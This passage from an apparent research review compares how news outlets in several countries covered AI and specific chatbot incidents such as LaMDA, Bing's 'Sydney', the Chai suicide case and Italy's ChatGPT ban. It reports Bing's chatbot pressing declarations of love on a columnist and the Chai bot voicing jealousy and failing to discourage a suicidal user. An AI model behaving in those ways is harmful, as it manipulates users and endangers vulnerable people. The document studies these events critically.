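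Lemoine's evidence was a long "interview" with LaMDA. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a colleague combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions, but none of LaMDA's answers. One question assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and the answer was yes. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly will often produce answers that agree with the questioner. The transcript therefore shows that LaMDA could write as if it had feelings, but it doesn't establish Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient.

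Google told the Post that there was "lots of evidence against" sentience. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, the company put Lemoine on leave because he had broken its confidentiality rules. He had hired a lawyer to argue that LaMDA had a right to exist, and had also talked to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Google dismissed him in July.

American editors wrote headlines about the machine's inner life. The public broadcaster's story, Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), mentioned a soul in its headline and opened with the question of whether AI can come alive. The Axios headline, *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), was just as bold, although the article included a warning that people have always been eager to see human traits in machines. But American reporters also published the rebuttal within two days.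 Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune, in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, that if AI researchers agreed on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Lemoine presented LaMDA itself as the potential victim, as many stories had presented Tay.

### Bing: a columnist and a declaration of love

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and let a limited group test it. One of the testers was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. He brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden and darker part of a personality, and asked the chatbot what its own might be like. It wrote about wanting to be free and alive. Later it called itself Sydney, said it loved Roose and told him he was unhappily married. He tried to change the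 subject, but it kept returning to love.

The Times published the whole transcript, so readers could check the story for themselves. The declarations of love pass the test for sensational reporting, since they are in the transcript and Roose had not asked for them. The headline over the transcript, which quoted the chatbot as saying "I Want to Be Alive", does less well. The chatbot wrote those words after Roose asked it to imagine a shadow self, but a reader who saw only the headline would have taken them for a wish.

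Columbia Journalism Review interviewed researchers and reporters who disliked this kind of wording. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society criticised the habit of saying that a tool thinks or knows, and gave the Bing story as an example. She thought reporters were missing how much money and power a few investors and companies were gaining. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, feared that the public would get a Hollywood version of AI. Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, suggested that newsroom style guides ban anthropomorphising chatbots.

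Roose's column was more careful than the headline on the transcript. He wrote that he knew the chatbot was not sentient and was predicting words. He worried that such programs would learn to influence their users and sometimes persuade them to do harmful things. Few of the people who shared the story remember it for that concern. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, saying that long sessions confused the program.

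British journalists covered Bing in the same way. The Guardian's headline the next day quoted the chatbot as wanting to destroy whatever it wanted.

### A death in Belgium

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot for six weeks. The man, whom the newspaper called Pierre, was a health researcher with two young children and had become extremely anxious about climate change. The chatbot was a character named Eliza on Chai, an app from a small American company. His widow said that without those conversations he would still be alive. La Libre's reporter had seen the messages, in which the chatbot expressed jealousy of Pierre's wife and did not try to dissuade him when he wrote about suicide.

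In Belgium, Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, called the death a serious precedent and said the country needed to establish who was responsible for such systems. A group of Belgian academics, including the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, published an open letter demanding that lawmakers act urgently on manipulative AI. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, so the academics could refer to a specific bill.

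American reporters covered this case as a story about the app and its maker rather than a machine's personality. Vice tested the app within two days and found that it still gave harmful answers about suicide. When Vice questioned the company, one of Chai's founders admitted with unusual directness that Chai itself had tuned the program to be more emotional and engaging, and said it would therefore be wrong to blame the makers of the free language model underneath.

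The published evidence does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, Pierre was already in great distress, and the causal claim comes from his grieving widow. Headlines that attributed the claim to her were accurate, but those that presented the chatbot as the cause went beyond the documents. The messages are still good evidence that the app was unsafe for someone in his condition. Families in the United States later brought similar claims to court.

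### The Italian suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, acted against a chatbot two weeks before Roose's column made the front page in New York. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Replika, an app offering an artificial companion, to stop using Italians' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

The ChatGPT case began on 20 March, when a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Garante opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI. News reports had also prompted the South Korean inquiry into Lee Luda. On 30 March the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the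 data of people in Italy, and the company switched ChatGPT off there.

On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions. Chiara (2025) lists a published privacy policy among them. OpenAI also had to run advertisements in Italy's main mass media explaining how ChatGPT used personal data. The service returned on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a question about the user's age.

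Some Europeans thought the regulator was at fault. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the ban disproportionate. The lawyer Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, wrote the day after the order that if the Garante had wanted to create a buzz, it had succeeded. On the law, he found the decision rushed and poorly reasoned, and thought it overlooked the main privacy questions that AI raises. His criticism was still about data protection, since he wanted a better legal case against ChatGPT's use of data and showed no interest in its personality.

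#### From the fine to the annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI 15 million euros that November. It accused the company of five things:

- failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 breach
- training its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data
- giving people inadequate information about that use
- having no system to check users' ages
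- not running the media campaign ordered in April 2023

It also ordered a new campaign, to run for six months on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under EU law, a company with a single European establishment deals with one lead regulator, in the country of that establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings. The judge held that an unfinished case has to move to the new lead regulator whatever kind of violation it concerns, and rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish violations completed before that date.

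The full grounds of the ruling, which became available on 28 May, show that the judge never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, had described the court as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The judge annulled only that 2024 decision. The emergency ban of 2023 was not before her, and she noted that national regulators may still take urgent provisional measures.

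The Garante had already sent its files on continuing violations to Ireland, so any ruling on those violations has to come from there. The Garante has continued to fine other chatbot companies. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, 158,000 euros over its privacy notice, protections for children and age checks, the Italian news agency Radiocor reported.

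### How far the contrast between America and Europe holds

| Case | Who was harmed? | Who acted? | Who is blamed? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | LaMDA, if Lemoine was right | The machine, or an engineer who misread it | Google for dismissing the claim, or Lemoine for making it | Ask for the program's consent, or stop building programs that pass for people |
| Bing | A shaken columnist | The chatbot | The chatbot, and Microsoft for releasing it early | Shorter conversations |
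| Chai | A man in distress, his wife and children | The chatbot, as its makers had tuned it | The company, and gaps in the law | Safety messages in the app, and clear legal responsibility |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Users, people whose data trained it, and children | OpenAI | OpenAI, or for critics the regulator | Suspension, a privacy notice, age checks, a public campaign |

The two stories that began in America focused on what the chatbot was like, while the two that began in Europe focused on what a company owed to the public. Researchers have not coded the coverage of these four cases, so the table is based on prominent articles and official documents. The events also differed, since the Bing story was about a chatbot declaring its love and the Italian one was about a bug that leaked data.

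Journalists on both sides of the Atlantic wrote similar stories when they covered the same event. The Guardian, for example, treated Bing as a character, and Vice treated Chai as a defective product. The law probably explains much of the remaining difference in coverage. On 30 March 2023, the day of the Italian order, a Washington campaign group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new releases of OpenAI's models. American reporters therefore had a complaint to cover, while Italian reporters had a state ban on ChatGPT.

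### An index of anxiety

The most detailed measurement of this period comes from Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024). *An Alien in the Newsroom* covers 1,682 headlines from one national and one regional newspaper in each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. The paper uses "AI anxiety" to mean the unease that writers create when they present AI as something alien that acts on its own and that nobody understands or controls.

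They built the index in four steps.

1. Software recorded features of each headline that earlier research had linked to anxiety or clickbait. These included whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it did something human, whether the headline mentioned a threat such as machines replacing people, and how many pronouns, question marks and references to the future it contained. Names of real people and places counted against anxiety.
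2. The researchers dropped the features that fitted poorly with the rest, which left nine, and put those on a common scale.
3. They applied principal component analysis, a method that looks for features that rise and fall together and combines them into a few weighted scores. It gave three scores per headline.
4. They added the three scores and stretched the totals to run from 0 to 10.

The number of AI headlines rose just over fivefold, from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the second. Negative sentiment rose by 58.84% and positive sentiment fell by 26.46%, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. A separate anxiety index rose by 10.59% overall, but it fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones. The researchers suggest that papers with experience of covering AI reported on it calmly, while those that had ignored the subject rushed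 to cover it.

That explanation is plausible, but the regional figure is weak. Judging by the growth rates in the study, the five regional papers published only about 100 AI headlines between them before ChatGPT. La Voz de Galicia, the Spanish paper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten, published 79 of those, but only about a third of the regional headlines afterwards. Some of the regional rise therefore probably comes from the change in each paper's share of the headlines, which would explain how the group's score could rise by 61% when the four regional papers with published figures rose by between 16% and 59%. The "before" score for the regional papers other than La Voz is based on roughly two dozen headlines in total.

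The index has other problems. Its scale has no natural zero because the researchers chose both ends, so a different minimum would have produced different percentages. The nine features are only loosely related, with a reliability of 0.587, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Easy wording also counts towards anxiety because it is a mark of clickbait, so a headline gets a worse score for being clear.

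The ranking of papers is still useful for comparing America and Europe. The Manchester Evening News, The Guardian and The New York Times scored highest, and the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Le Monde and La Voz de Galicia lowest. On this measure, the British press is closer to the American press than to that of continental Europe.

### Danger in the news

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied the full text of 5,846 articles from the same twelve months. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. Their software labelled the situation each word evokes and the role of each participant in it. In "artists warn against AI", for instance, it would record a warning, with artists as the speakers. Linguists call these situations semantic frames, which are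 much smaller units than news frames.

The share of articles with at least one frame of danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it, and frames of warning became three times as common. A sentence about danger can also present AI as protection against it, so two people read 400 of these sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One judged that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The researchers had already selected these sentences for their talk of danger, so the percentages don't apply to AI coverage as a whole.

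Much of the increase came from real, specific abuses such as fraud. But vague threats roughly doubled as a share of the danger sentences. In these, the writer never said what AI might do or to whom, so readers could do very little with the warning.

The same researchers looked for human-like wording, such as AI thinking, knowing or speaking. They found 190 such sentences before ChatGPT and 1,011 after it, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. Readers saw more of this wording in 2023 because there was so much more news about AI, even though writers became slightly less likely to use it in any given sentence. The count leaves out pronouns and human names, which are important in coverage of a chatbot that calls itself Sydney.

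British headlines from early 2023 were gloomier. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 of them by theme and put 248, or 37%, under "impending danger", a broad category that covered job losses as well as Elon Musk's warning of annihilation. Another 26% explained what the technology was or announced a product, and 13% described something useful. The newspaper's political leaning made little difference. The study begins after ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show that headlines had become more alarming.

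Few headlines were about actual failures. Roe and Perkins put 77 headlines, or 11%, under the technology's negative capabilities. Most of their examples are mistakes that had already happened, including ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had been jailed for bribery, over which he threatened to sue. Over three times as many headlines were about future dangers.

For *Hallucinating a political future*, Yadlin and Marciano (2024) gathered 16,600 English-language items about ChatGPT from its first year and identified the three days with the most coverage. On those days, Google unveiled its rival chatbot Bard, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned of AI's dangers after leaving Google, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Congress. None of these events was a chatbot incident. The search only included items with ChatGPT in the headline or subject, so it would have missed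 many stories about Bing and Chai. Coverage of the Italian ban did qualify, but the ban did not produce one of the three busiest days. If the news changed what people thought of AI in 2023, incidents were only one part of the coverage they had read.

### Alarm, hype and caution

European reporters already tended to compare machines with humans before ChatGPT appeared. In *AI Errors?*, Barassi, Scharenberg and colleagues (2022) examined how German, French and British media covered mistakes by systems that profile people, such as facial recognition. Barassi reports that the researchers read 520 articles over two years. According to Patra's *Reporting AI Errors?*, journalists from 2020 to 2022 questioned whether algorithms can understand people, but often wrote with awe or fear and kept comparing machine error with human error. There was little in-depth discussion of injustice and human rights.

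This counts against the simple view of Europeans as sober defenders of rights, because European law and vulnerable people should have been central to coverage of this subject. The researchers interpreted the articles without counting their features, so they cannot say how common sensational articles were or which of the three countries had the most. They studied coverage of profiling systems, and reporters may write differently about chatbots.

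Other researchers have found American newspapers rather restrained. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three trained coders read 208 articles about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Few writers made grand promises about AI, and more complained that it had fallen short of earlier ones. Over half of the articles mentioned the technology's shortcomings, while only five mentioned mass unemployment.

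This contradicts the studies of danger less than it seems to. Vicsek and her co-authors define hype as extravagant optimism, so a newspaper full of dire warnings would not count as hyped. Their sample runs from July 2021 to June 2022, so it includes the first weeks of the LaMDA story but ends five months before ChatGPT's release and doesn't include the same newspapers' coverage of Bing.

Research covering the period after the launch gives some support to the cautious picture. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo up to September 2023 and found less hype than critics had assumed, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They criticised journalists for presenting AI as inevitable, which suits the companies selling it. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that The New York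 Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy, so the chatbot's personality was not the usual subject even in The New York Times, which had published Sydney's declarations of love.

Whom a reporter quotes may matter more than the country the reporter works in. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits dominated in 71% of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Articles that quoted former company employees leaned towards drawbacks, and those that quoted politicians did so more strongly. Part of this difference comes from the choice of story, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company. But the pattern is one reason to expect more negative coverage of an incident, because reporters are then likely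 to quote a regulator or a bereaved family.

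## What studies find when they compare coverage between countries

Researchers who compare countries usually count news about AI in general, or about ChatGPT, rather than about one incident. Their samples mix stories about chatbots that insulted users with stories about self-driving cars, exam cheating and chip makers' profits, so nobody can use them to tell whether Indian reporters criticized a particular failure more harshly than American reporters did.

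The samples are still useful as a baseline, because they show what people in each country were used to reading about AI when a chatbot failed. A Korean who has read for a year about what AI will do for Samsung may understand an incident differently from a South African who has read about AI and inequality. Without a baseline, researchers could also mistake routine coverage for a reaction to an incident if a country's newspapers write a lot about the misuse of AI every month.

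### Harms reported in six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared the harms that news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa linked to AI.

1. They searched GDELT, an automated index of world news, for 40 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "self-driving car" in English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After dropping press-release sites and other outlets missing from a list of national news sources, they had 178,172 web addresses.
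2. A program tried to download each article and succeeded with 31,252, or 17.5%. The others had disappeared or sat behind a paywall or sign-up page.
3. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classified each article by whether it described an effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. This left 20,935.
4. GPT-4o then produced a one-sentence summary of each harmful effect in those articles, which gave 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles.
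5. Finally, GPT-4o sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risks.

The researchers checked GPT-4o against their own reading. It scored 0.82 at spotting effects in 300 articles and 0.90 at choosing the category for 300 harms, on a scale where 1 means it missed nothing and added nothing. They also compared 50 summaries with the original articles and were satisfied with 48. These are good results, but the researchers did not report them by country. If GPT-4o misread Indian stories more often than American ones, the study could show a difference between the two countries' coverage that doesn't exist.

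The table gives the share of articles in each country that mentioned each type of harm. One article can mention several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Type of harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
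| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| System failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Over-reliance and loss of control over one's choices | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
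| Number of articles | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The percentages are shares of the articles that reported at least one harm, and the table omits the thousands of articles that reported none. The figure of 15.5% means that when an Indian site reported a harm, it was less likely than an American one to mention discrimination or toxic content. The percentages can't show whether the Indian press worries less about AI than the American press.

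Part of that gap arises because the Indian articles mentioned fewer harms, an average of 2.6 each compared with 3.0 in the American ones, and so had fewer chances to fall into any given category. Israeli articles also averaged 2.6, which makes their high figure for discrimination more striking. Allaham and colleagues suggest that conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid may explain the high figures in Israel and South Africa, but add that they lack the local expertise to interpret the results for individual countries.

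The ratio of articles on malicious use to articles on system failures is more informative, and comes closest to showing who is blamed. Deepfake fraud has a human culprit, while a system that doesn't work points towards the company that made it. The ratio was 2.7 in Australia, 2.3 in India and 1.5 in the United States, so American readers of news about AI harm were more used to hearing that something was wrong with the technology itself. However, the failure category covers fears that a future AI will escape human control as well as defective products.

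Over-reliance and loss of control received the least coverage in all six countries. This category includes emotional dependence on a chatbot, so it is the most relevant one to several of the incidents since 2023. The low figures may understate how often editors covered such cases, because GPT-4o had to assign each harm to a single category and did worst on this one, with a score of 0.76. The death in Belgium, for example, could have gone here or under discrimination and toxicity, which includes content that encourages people to do something dangerous. The sample also ends in October 2024, before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

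#### How far the six-country figures can be trusted

The researchers used only English-language articles, which matters least for Britain and most for India. Readers of Hindi, Tamil or Bengali newspapers may have seen quite different coverage. Four websites represent the whole Indian press, and two of them, The Times of India and NDTV, supplied 76% of the articles. The Jerusalem Post supplied 71% of the Israeli articles, and the Daily Maverick supplied 72% of the South African ones.

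The Israeli and South African samples are also small. Israel's 25.9% for discrimination and toxicity represents 69 of 266 articles. Even if those 266 were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere between about 21% and 31%, so the gap with America's 20.2% might be large or almost nothing. The gap between India and the United States is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of websites could easily explain it.

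The program could only download free pages, so paywalled outlets are under-represented. The Guardian, which has no paywall, supplied 38% of the British articles. Some country labels are also wrong. The American list includes Channel NewsAsia, which is Singaporean, and The Economist, which is British, although together they make up less than 2% of the American articles.

None of the six countries belongs to the European Union, which is a serious gap because European outlets publish so much on the subject. The European Commission's research service counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI alone in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025 (JRC, 2025).

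#### One country, several presses

Allaham and his co-authors also sorted the American outlets by political leaning and found differences as large as some of those between countries. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. The right-wing share was higher than the overall share in any of the six countries.

Right-wing and left-wing outlets also meant different things by discrimination. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the American founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. A national percentage doesn't show such differences. For example, 15.5% of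 the Indian articles mentioned discrimination or toxicity, but that figure doesn't show whether they were about caste, religion, insults to politicians or events in California.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider study by the same team, covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries but gives less detail about each country. Harms to society received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related harms, while existential and environmental risks received the least. The study's categories differ from those in the six-country study, so the figures can't be combined.

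### Tone around the world

To measure whether coverage is favorable or unfavorable overall, researchers use software that scores the tone of a text, since a count of harms doesn't show this.

Muhammad Bilal Zafar's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* uses GDELT's records of 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages, published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The general tone was cautiously optimistic. News from South and East Asia was more positive than average, while Western media showed more of the scepticism that leads to calls for regulation. Hindi, Urdu and Spanish sources were more optimistic than Arabic and Russian ones.

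Covering many languages is a great advantage over the English-only studies, but it also makes tone harder to compare. Hindi newspapers may use warmer words than Russian ones on every subject, so the gap between them may have little to do with AI. A researcher could check by comparing each language's AI news with its news about other subjects, such as cars or banks.

Tone also depends on the subject of a story. In *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, business articles were more positive than the rest, and articles on regulation and security were neutral to negative. One country's press can therefore look much friendlier to AI than another's even if reporters in both treat each subject the same way. For example, if every business story scores +2 and every regulation story −1, a country that publishes 80 business stories and 20 on regulation averages +1.4, while one that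 publishes 40 and 60 averages +0.2.

Commercial research has produced similar findings to Zafar's. Carma, a media monitoring company, analysed 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets and judged 57% of them positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. European coverage was more cautious, and outlets in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development.

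"Western" may be too broad a label for both American and European newspapers. In *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the one American newspaper was more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, while the four European outlets were more balanced. The comparison covers only 35 articles across the five outlets, so it is weak evidence at best.

Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,787 articles from 12 rich and poor countries and found that coverage of AI had grown sharply. Several researchers have found the same in single countries. Allaham and colleagues list Ittefaq and colleagues' study among those that map themes and tone, which seldom look at risks separately.

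Some comparisons find more similarity than difference. Magalhães and Smit studied an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper. Writers at all three treated the consequences of AI as uncertain and compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester. They also described similar struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens. These are all serious newspapers for educated readers, though, and a comparison of tabloids or local television might have turned out differently.

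### China, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

#### China

ChatGPT wasn't officially available in China, yet China led the world in online searches for it. In *Buzz Across Borders*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2025) investigated what drove the Chinese coverage. They collected every post about ChatGPT on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in the year after the chatbot's launch, and separated the 30,061 posts by news outlets from the 226,374 by other users. For comparison, they gathered 71,457 English-language news articles from around the world and 807,508 Facebook posts.

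English-language outlets began writing about ChatGPT almost at once. Chinese outlets largely ignored it until late January 2023, covered it intensely in February, and had mostly lost interest about four months later.

Chen and colleagues then ran Granger tests on the daily changes in these numbers, to see whether the previous five days of one series improved a forecast of another series based on its own past. Discussion on Weibo helped to forecast Chinese news (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times), as did Facebook posts (p = 0.013). For English-language news, the p-value was right at the conventional limit of 0.05.

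The researchers conclude that foreign attention influenced Chinese news, but their test shows only that it predicted Chinese news. If English-language sites report a Google chatbot announcement within hours and Chinese sites report it the next day, the same pattern would appear even if no Chinese editor had read a foreign story. The strongest predictor was domestic, so Chinese editors may have been watching Weibo more than the foreign press.

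The researchers also used a topic model, giving it typical words for each theme in advance. Chinese outlets wrote more about technology companies, both Chinese (18.5% of stories, against 14.9% in the English-language news) and American (17.4% against 14.6%). They wrote less about education (10.9% against 16.2%), ethical and legal concerns (12.9% against 14.9%) and regulation (10.0% against 11.4%). All the differences are statistically significant, but with about 81,000 stories, even trivial differences would be. Except for education, the proportions were fairly similar.

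Commercial outlets led the February rush. Between 27 January and 9 February, the financial service Cailian Press posted 80 items and Sina Tech posted 64. The ten most active accounts included no Communist Party media or main traditional outlets. Many outlets repeated the same hashtags and named the same few companies and entrepreneurs. The most shared posts were about ERNIE Bot, Baidu's planned rival to ChatGPT. One, reposted 6,602 times, also reported that Baidu's shares had risen almost 6%. Chen and colleagues see this coverage as techno-nationalism, meaning that writers treated a Chinese chatbot as proof of national strength.

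#### South Korea

Kim and Jung studied 56,468 articles about generative AI from 115 South Korean outlets, carried on the portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. They grouped the articles' 1.78 million sentences by theme. The six largest themes were companies adopting AI; robots and language services; new products such as Microsoft's Copilot; the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix; company earnings; and investing in shares.

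These six themes are largely commercial, but together they account for only about 12% of the sentences. The rest are spread over dozens of smaller themes, so although business was the most prominent subject in the Korean coverage, it was not the only one.

The researchers also collected the ten most-liked comments under each article, 68,393 in total, and write that negative themes dominated, including the regulation of games, cryptocurrency losses and fake news. They based this judgement on the themes and did not measure tone. The largest theme was short selling, in which investors bet that a share price will fall. A reader who complains that short sellers are holding down Samsung's shares is angry about the stock market and may still view AI favourably.

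Kim and Jung also measured how closely the wording of each theme matched descriptions of 22 known risks. On average, the news scored slightly higher than the comments, but the researchers consider scores that low meaningless. Misuse of AI and disruption of industries scored high in both. Job losses were among the five closest matches only for the comments, and cybersecurity only for the news. Readers and reporters therefore seem to have worried about partly different things, but the study doesn't establish that readers were more negative about AI than reporters.

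#### Taiwan

Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles from four Taiwanese news outlets in a master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*. Reporters tended to be optimistic about the technology, though they also wrote about its risks. They often linked it to Taiwan's competitiveness and national development, because Taiwanese companies make many of the chips that AI needs.

#### Singapore and a gap for Japan

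Singapore has no chip maker or chatbot company of comparable importance, but its government has invested heavily in AI, partly to make up for a small workforce. For *Exploring AI identity*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues had people code 336 articles about AI that communicates, such as chatbots and news-writing programs, from three major Singaporean news sites. The articles mostly emphasised benefits and progress, and they presented the technology as a tool rather than as humanlike. After ChatGPT appeared, the sites wrote more about risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict.

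The Singaporean study is the only one of the four Asian studies in which researchers checked for anthropomorphic reporting. Its result contrasts with the American headlines about Sydney's wish to be alive, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the study's sample covers ordinary news about many kinds of software, while the headlines were about one extraordinary conversation.

None of the four studies covers Japan, and Japanese newspapers may not resemble Korean or Taiwanese ones. Japan's large newspapers, electronics industry and long tradition of friendly fictional robots could each make its coverage different.

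### Why coverage might differ

#### Domestic AI industries

A strong local industry is the best-supported explanation for what newspapers write about. Chinese outlets covered Baidu, Korean outlets covered Samsung and SK Hynix, and Taiwanese outlets covered the chip supply chain. Business stories tend to be positive, so this focus could also explain some of the optimism in East Asian news, even if journalists there don't favor AI more than journalists elsewhere.

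The size of a country's AI industry explains tone less well. The United States has the richest AI companies in the world, yet Zafar found more scepticism in Western media and more optimism in Spanish-language news, although no Spanish-speaking country has an AI industry of similar size. Perhaps a country's position in the AI race matters more. A Taiwanese or Chinese reporter can write about AI as a race in which their side is catching up, while an American reporter is more likely to write about companies that are already powerful and may need restraining. Testing this guess would require comparing stories on the same subject in leading and catching-up countries.

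A local industry does not guarantee lenient coverage when a company's chatbot fails. South Korean reporters followed the case of Lee Luda, a chatbot made by the South Korean company Scatter Lab, through investigations, complaints and a lawsuit.

#### Press freedom

Censorship limited what Chinese editors could print about BabyQ in 2017, but its effects are much harder to find in general news about AI. Chinese outlets wrote somewhat less about regulation and ethical concerns than English-language outlets did, which is consistent with censorship, but the gaps were only 1.4 and 2 percentage points. The largest gap was in coverage of education, which is not a forbidden subject. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that problems such as student cheating were less relevant in China because few people there could use ChatGPT. They leave the role of press freedom to future research.

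Some of the effect may also be missing from their data. Weibo removes posts that break its rules, and the count would not include posts that disappeared before the researchers collected their data.

Enthusiastic coverage doesn't require censorship either. Marketing-Interactive, a trade publication, reports on a survey in which China, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had the highest public trust in AI and excitement about it, and the media's mood closely matched the public's. South Korea has a competitive press that regularly attacks governments and large companies. Singapore licenses its news outlets, yet its news sites shifted towards covering risks and regulation after ChatGPT's launch.

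Press freedom probably affects coverage of incidents more than everyday coverage, especially who gets the blame. A censor with no reason to protect an American company whose chatbot insulted somebody would still have good reason to stop a story that blamed the state for failing to supervise a domestic company. Counting how often newspapers mention regulation will not show this difference.

#### Company and agency sources

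Reporters who rely on companies for information may write more favourable stories unless they put that information into context, which Vicsek and colleagues consider an important part of a journalist's role. Carma's international figures fit this explanation, since chief executives were the most visible commentators on AI and the most consistently positive.

But reporters' choice of sources can explain differences between countries only if reporters in different countries quote different people. If newspapers in Delhi, Seoul and London all quote OpenAI's chief executive, their coverage should become more alike, which may be part of the reason Magalhães and Smit found such similar ideas in American, Dutch and Brazilian papers. Reporters do seem to quote local companies where there are any. In China, the most cited companies included Baidu, Alibaba and Xiaomi alongside OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.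 This explanation therefore overlaps with the first one, because a country with its own AI industry has local executives for reporters to quote.

The influence of news agencies is harder to assess because neither Allaham and colleagues nor Kim and Jung describe removing repeated agency stories from their samples. One dispatch that ten outlets printed may therefore count ten times. Chen and colleagues found three Chinese outlets distributing essentially the same post with the same video. If an Indian and a British site both run the same Reuters report about an American chatbot, their coverage will look identical even if their editors view the story differently. National differences are more likely to appear when local reporters have a reason to write the story themselves, such as when the chatbot has said something about their own prime minister.

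## 2024 and 2025: Gemini, Grok and the Indian government

On 22 February 2024 the Indian writer Arnab Ray posted screenshots on X of Google's chatbot Gemini answering whether each of three politicians was a fascist. Gemini wrote that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist", according to Outlook India's *Govt Likely To Issue Notice To Google*. Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024) reported that Gemini cited the Hindu nationalism of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a crackdown on dissent, and violence against religious minorities. Gemini called the question about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, "complex and highly contested", and recommended a Google search in response to the one about Donald Trump.

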